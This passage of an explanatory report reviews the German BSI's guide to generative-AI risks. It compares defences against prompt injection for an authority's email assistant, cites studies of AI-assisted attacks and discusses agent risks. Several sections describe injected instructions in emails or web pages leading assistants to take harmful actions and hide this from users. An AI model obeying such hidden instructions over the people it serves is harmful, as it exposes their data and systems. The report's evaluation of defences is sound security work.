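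Progent, which also limits the assistant's actions, let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Before each action, CaMeL checks where the details of that action came from.

Both approaches can make an assistant less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that assistants completed by a quarter to a half. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, and CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent lowered it by at most 7 points, but on a second, more open-ended set of tasks, two models completed fewer than 7% with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. Only ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive detail comes from untrusted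 text, gave good protection on both sets without a large drop in completed tasks. Ma and several colleagues had developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

Simple limits on which tools an assistant may use can reduce successful attacks. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had a language model list the tools each task needed before the assistant read any outside text, and checked every action against that plan. In recorded runs of an older assistant, this reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also raised an alarm in 40% of harmless tasks. Looser rules blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection. The benefit for newer models is less certain, because a current assistant resisted the same attacks without any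 help in a live trial. Shavit also works for a security company.

The constrained assistant in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) resisted every adapted attack, but the researchers had supplied ideal rules for each task. Writing such rules requires knowing in advance what the assistant will need to do, which is difficult for the authority. When a user asked an assistant to do whatever a document said, 54.2% of the adapted attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. The 54.2% comes from only 24 cases, but a mailbox full of citizens' requests creates this kind of open task. DRIFT and Progent kept attacks rare on such tasks largely because they often allowed the assistant only to read.

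When attackers adapt, limiting a model's rights has worked better than filtering. Most of the figures come from models that developers have since replaced, but its advantage doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

### What the authority should do, and what risk remains

The authority should therefore begin with M17 and limit what the assistant can read as well as what it can send. Allowing replies only to the original sender isn't enough, since the sender may be the attacker. For each email, the search should return only general guidance and, once the authority has checked that the sender is entitled to see it, the file of the case concerned. This reduces the damage from both R25 and R28.

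The assistant should only write drafts, and an employee should send them after seeing the recipient and the full text, not just the model's summary. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers generally had to trigger a harmful action and hide the manipulation from the user, and they succeeded against all 13 models. Long activity logs are also hard for people to check, so logging (M19) is likely to help more with investigating incidents than with preventing them. A filter is still worth adding because it stops simple attacks.

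To counter R18, the authority should keep incoming email out of the document store and let only named employees add documents. To counter R2, it can run a model on its own hardware or choose a provider whose contract forbids training on the authority's data.

Several risks remain. An email may still distort a draft without the employee noticing, for example by making it state the wrong deadline, and someone who approves dozens of correct drafts a day may stop reading them closely (R8). The assistant can reveal details from the one file it is allowed to read, such as the name of a neighbour who objected to a building application. An employee can add a false document to the store, by mistake or on purpose. With a rented model, the provider still processes the emails. An authority could reasonably accept these risks for questions about opening hours or forms. For benefits or permits, where a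 wrong or indiscreet reply can do serious harm, it may be better not to connect the assistant to case files.

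## Who has used the report, and which of its judgements still hold?

Since 2023, German authorities and associations have put copies of the BSI's guide online, recommended it and cited it. The documented citations only refer readers to the guide or take a general statement from it. The BSI intended users to go through the 28 risks for a particular application and choose measures, but that kind of work leaves few public records.

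### Citations, recommendations and copies

The BSI cited the guide to parliament three weeks after releasing version 1.0. The digital committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023 and asked for written answers to 18 questions. In its answers, the BSI (2023) listed three kinds of misuse and seven kinds of risk, from invented content to dependence on the provider, and referred the committee to the guide for a full account.

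In *Generative KI* (2024), an introduction for employees of the state of Hesse, the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation cites version 1.0 of the report when advising caution with confidential information. The ministry explains that everything entered into an external language model goes to the company that runs it, and that add-ons may pass the data on to others. It also lists the report as further reading. The working group behind the text met between October and December 2023, before version 1.1 existed, which probably explains why it used version 1.0.

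The federal digital ministry (BMDS) guidelines on using AI in the federal administration, *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, cite the BSI report in a footnote, alongside AIC4, as an example of a detailed analysis of opportunities and risks. The head of each authority decides which AI systems staff may use and must consider information security, data protection and official secrecy, but the footnote doesn't oblige anyone to work through the BSI's list.

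The most recent of these citations comes from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of almost 200 AI experts that the federal research ministry founded in 2017. Its white paper of April 2026, *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (Houdeau and Peissner), cites version 2.0 for the view that generative AI is powerful but critical for security, because it can be a route for attacks as well as a tool for analysing them. It also cites the report in urging companies to consider security from the design stage onwards. It cites the report for these broad principles, not for any individual risk or measure.

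The same white paper contains something close to a risk analysis. In two workshops, its contributors examined the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of generative AI in knowledge management, industrial production and software development. Their description of the method doesn't mention the BSI report's 28 risks, although that list of threats would have suited the task.

The *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025) from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, doesn't cite the BSI report, but it does cite other BSI publications, including a 2023 warning about indirect prompt injections. The BSI also influenced Bitkom's *Leitfaden* directly, because Jan Ibisch of the agency's AI security unit wrote the chapter on attacks. That chapter groups attacks much as the BSI report does, into poisoning, evasion and the extraction of models or data.

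Bitkom also considers how likely such attacks are, which the BSI's cross-reference table does not show. It cites a survey of 139 industrial users of AI, of whom about 17% reported attempts to deceive or bypass their systems. Only five cases could be identified more specifically, three as evasion and two as poisoning. Bitkom concluded that attacks on the specific weaknesses of AI were still a minor problem compared with ordinary cyberattacks, partly because ordinary methods usually take criminals less effort, but it expected them to increase markedly. The survey appeared in 2023, so it is a poor guide to the risks of today's LLM applications.

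Other organisations passed the report on. A housing industry magazine hosts a copy of version 1.0, and the Liechtenstein bankers' association hosts a later German edition. DataGuidance summarised the purpose of version 1.1. The article *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*, in an actuaries' magazine, recommended version 1.0 and included a QR code for it. The recommendation was hardly independent, since its author, according to the accompanying biography, began building up the BSI's AI security unit in August 2021.

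None of these publications criticises the guide or compares its list with real incidents. Most mention it only in passing, so the absence of criticism is not strong evidence of approval. Organisations may also be using the list without publishing their risk analyses, since they have good reason to keep their weaknesses private. The clearest documented application is still the BSI's own check before it used a language model to help translate the guide.

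### Does a lack of expertise still hold back AI-written malware?

The judgement that most needs rechecking is that, as of January 2025, there was no evidence of a noticeable increase in malware due to LLMs (R14). Alt and colleagues expected antivirus programs and attackers' lack of expertise to keep the danger small.

Yet other points in the same entry weaken this reassurance. Attackers with little technical skill could already get models to write malicious code, and one popular model could automatically produce code to exploit critical vulnerabilities. Alt and colleagues also thought that powerful models might advance polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code, making it harder to detect with antivirus programs that look for familiar code. Both of the BSI's reasons therefore depended on what models could do at the time and were unlikely to last as models improved.

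The BSI has since lowered its assessment of Germany's IT security situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", according to its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). Its latest annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026.

The email provider mailbox gives further figures from the annual report in a blog post, mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026):

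- The BSI's new index of the overall situation, set at 100 for 2024, averaged 170 points, 50% more than in the previous year.
- The attack surface, meaning all the systems, services and access points through which attackers could get in, grew more than any other part of the index.
- The average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability fell from almost two months to eight days.

The German news agency dpa also reports the eight days, in *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit*.

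None of these figures measures how much malware AI has written. A larger attack surface means more systems are exposed, whatever tools the attackers use. The drop to eight days is more suggestive. mailbox's company blog attributes it to AI systems that find vulnerabilities on their own and supply matching attack tools, but the figure alone can't confirm this. If the explanation is right, the change concerns R12, the use of models to learn about vulnerabilities, at least as much as R14. Attackers could break into more systems, and do so sooner, without producing much new malware.

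Other assessments give AI a larger role in cyberattacks than version 2.0 did. Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI*, a web page from a German IT security research institute, describes how attackers can use LLMs to identify vulnerabilities quickly and to combine public information with other data to prepare precise attacks, even without technical expertise. This only partly contradicts the BSI, because preparing an attack takes different skills from spreading malware widely. The BSI has also become more worried. According to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026), an August news report, the agency and Germany's domestic intelligence service expect increasingly capable AI models to make the threat worse.

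The BSI's statement of January 2025 may well have been right at the time, but an organisation that draws up a risk analysis now should not rely on it to rate AI-assisted attacks as unlikely. The defences against such attacks are mostly outside the 20 measures, which largely concern the models an organisation builds, runs or uses itself. If attackers need eight days instead of two months, the organisation has to install security updates much faster.

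### How far does the report cover agents?

An AI agent is an application in which a model plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. None of the 28 risks in version 2.0 is specific to agents, which Alt and colleagues treat as LLM applications with the right to act. Under R3, they warn that such an application may make unwanted purchases or send and delete emails if it acts on the model's outputs by itself. R16 covers applications that run code written by the model. M17 is the main measure for limiting what these applications can do.

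This is enough to find the main dangers of a single agent with a few tools, such as the authority's email assistant. The existing entries fit less well when several agents work together or when nobody looks at the intermediate steps.

In May 2023, the Bundestag's committee had already asked the BSI about the next stages of generative AI, such as agents, and where the greatest opportunities for society and the economy lay. The BSI didn't answer this question, the committee's sixteenth. That doesn't show that the agency had overlooked the risks, since the question was about opportunities and the BSI also left four others unanswered, three of them about industrial policy.

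By 2026, BSI staff were also addressing agents explicitly. In *Risiken (generativer) KI*, their slides for local authorities, Alef and Ibisch keep the guide's three classes of risk but add a separate slide on agents. They describe agents as systems that plan and delegate tasks, use tools and outside data, and coordinate with other agents. They warn that agents intensify known risks such as prompt injection, that they lack transparency, and that they make it unclear who is responsible.

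The known risks become worse with agents. If a chatbot misreads a document, the user gets a wrong answer and may notice it, but an agent may act on the mistake and base its next steps on the result.

Unclear responsibility is harder to deal with under version 2.0. It assigns duties to developers, operators and users with the letters D, O and U, which works well when one organisation operates one application. But an authority's agent might pass a task to a software company's agent, which then follows an instruction hidden in a web page. Both organisations would be operators, and the letters don't show which of them should have filtered the page or limited the agent's rights. They would have to agree on this in their contract.

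Alef and Ibisch also extend the list of channels through which an agent can leak data, naming tools and MCP servers as well as external images and web pages. MCP servers connect a model to other programs and data sources through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An agent that was fairly safe because it could not send information out can lose this protection when someone connects another tool. The operator should therefore check the BSI's three conditions for critical damage before the agent first goes into service and again after every such change.

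Greater autonomy also makes M20, the review of outputs by people, harder to carry out. Houdeau and Peissner describe four stages of automation in software development, from a tool that completes a programmer's code to software that AI creates without a conventional development process. They stress that the scenario is hypothetical. The challenges they list include a loss of control from the second stage onwards and a loss of the ability to intervene at the last stage. A person can review an output only if the process pauses long enough for them to see it, so an organisation has to build such pauses into an agent.

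Sometimes the best decision is not to use an agent. Alef and Ibisch first ask whether a task needs AI at all, much as in version 1.0. They then ask which method suits the task, whether that method is feasible, and whether its risks and the cost of reducing them are proportionate to the benefit.

Their example is an authority that checks incoming documents. Some of the checks need no AI, because other software can automate them. AI can help recognise objects in pictures, and an LLM can highlight the relevant passages in a long application. They reject an agent that makes bank transfers based on the document, because they consider the risk of a wrong payment intolerable. The example reaches a clear decision for each task, which readers of the 28 risks would otherwise have to work out themselves.

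### What has the BSI published since version 2.0?

The BSI has published its newer advice in separate documents and left the January 2025 text unchanged. Alef and Ibisch still recommend that local authorities read the report, together with a brochure on using AI safely, a management briefing on generative AI for companies, and papers by an expert group on AI security. The BSI evidently still regards the report as the general introduction to the subject.

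Two topics from the guide now have their own papers. One covers evasion attacks, and the other, which the BSI wrote with its French counterpart ANSSI, applies zero trust to LLM systems. Under zero trust, no part of a system relies on another merely because both are on the same network, and every request is checked. In an LLM application, this means the surrounding software shouldn't trust the model's output either. This extends M17, which limits the rights of the whole application, by also checking what passes between its parts.

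The BSI has also moved towards requirements that an auditor could check. In 2023, it told the Bundestag's committee that there was still a lack of suitable criteria, methods and tools for proving that an AI system meets its requirements. The guide did not supply them. The draft audit framework of July 2026 addresses this problem, so it complements the list of risks rather than replacing it.

Early in 2026, according to Alef and Ibisch, the agency was also working on AI requirements for Grundschutz++, the planned successor to IT-Grundschutz, and on a minimum standard for AI applications and models from outside providers. The Grundschutz++ requirements would bring AI into the catalogue that many organisations already use for the rest of their IT.

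The minimum standard could help most with dependence on the provider (R1) and the confidentiality of inputs (R2). Under M1, an organisation has to judge for itself whether a provider's answers are good enough. The standard could specify which answers are acceptable. That would make the decision easier for the heads of federal authorities, who decide under the BMDS guidelines which systems their staff may use.
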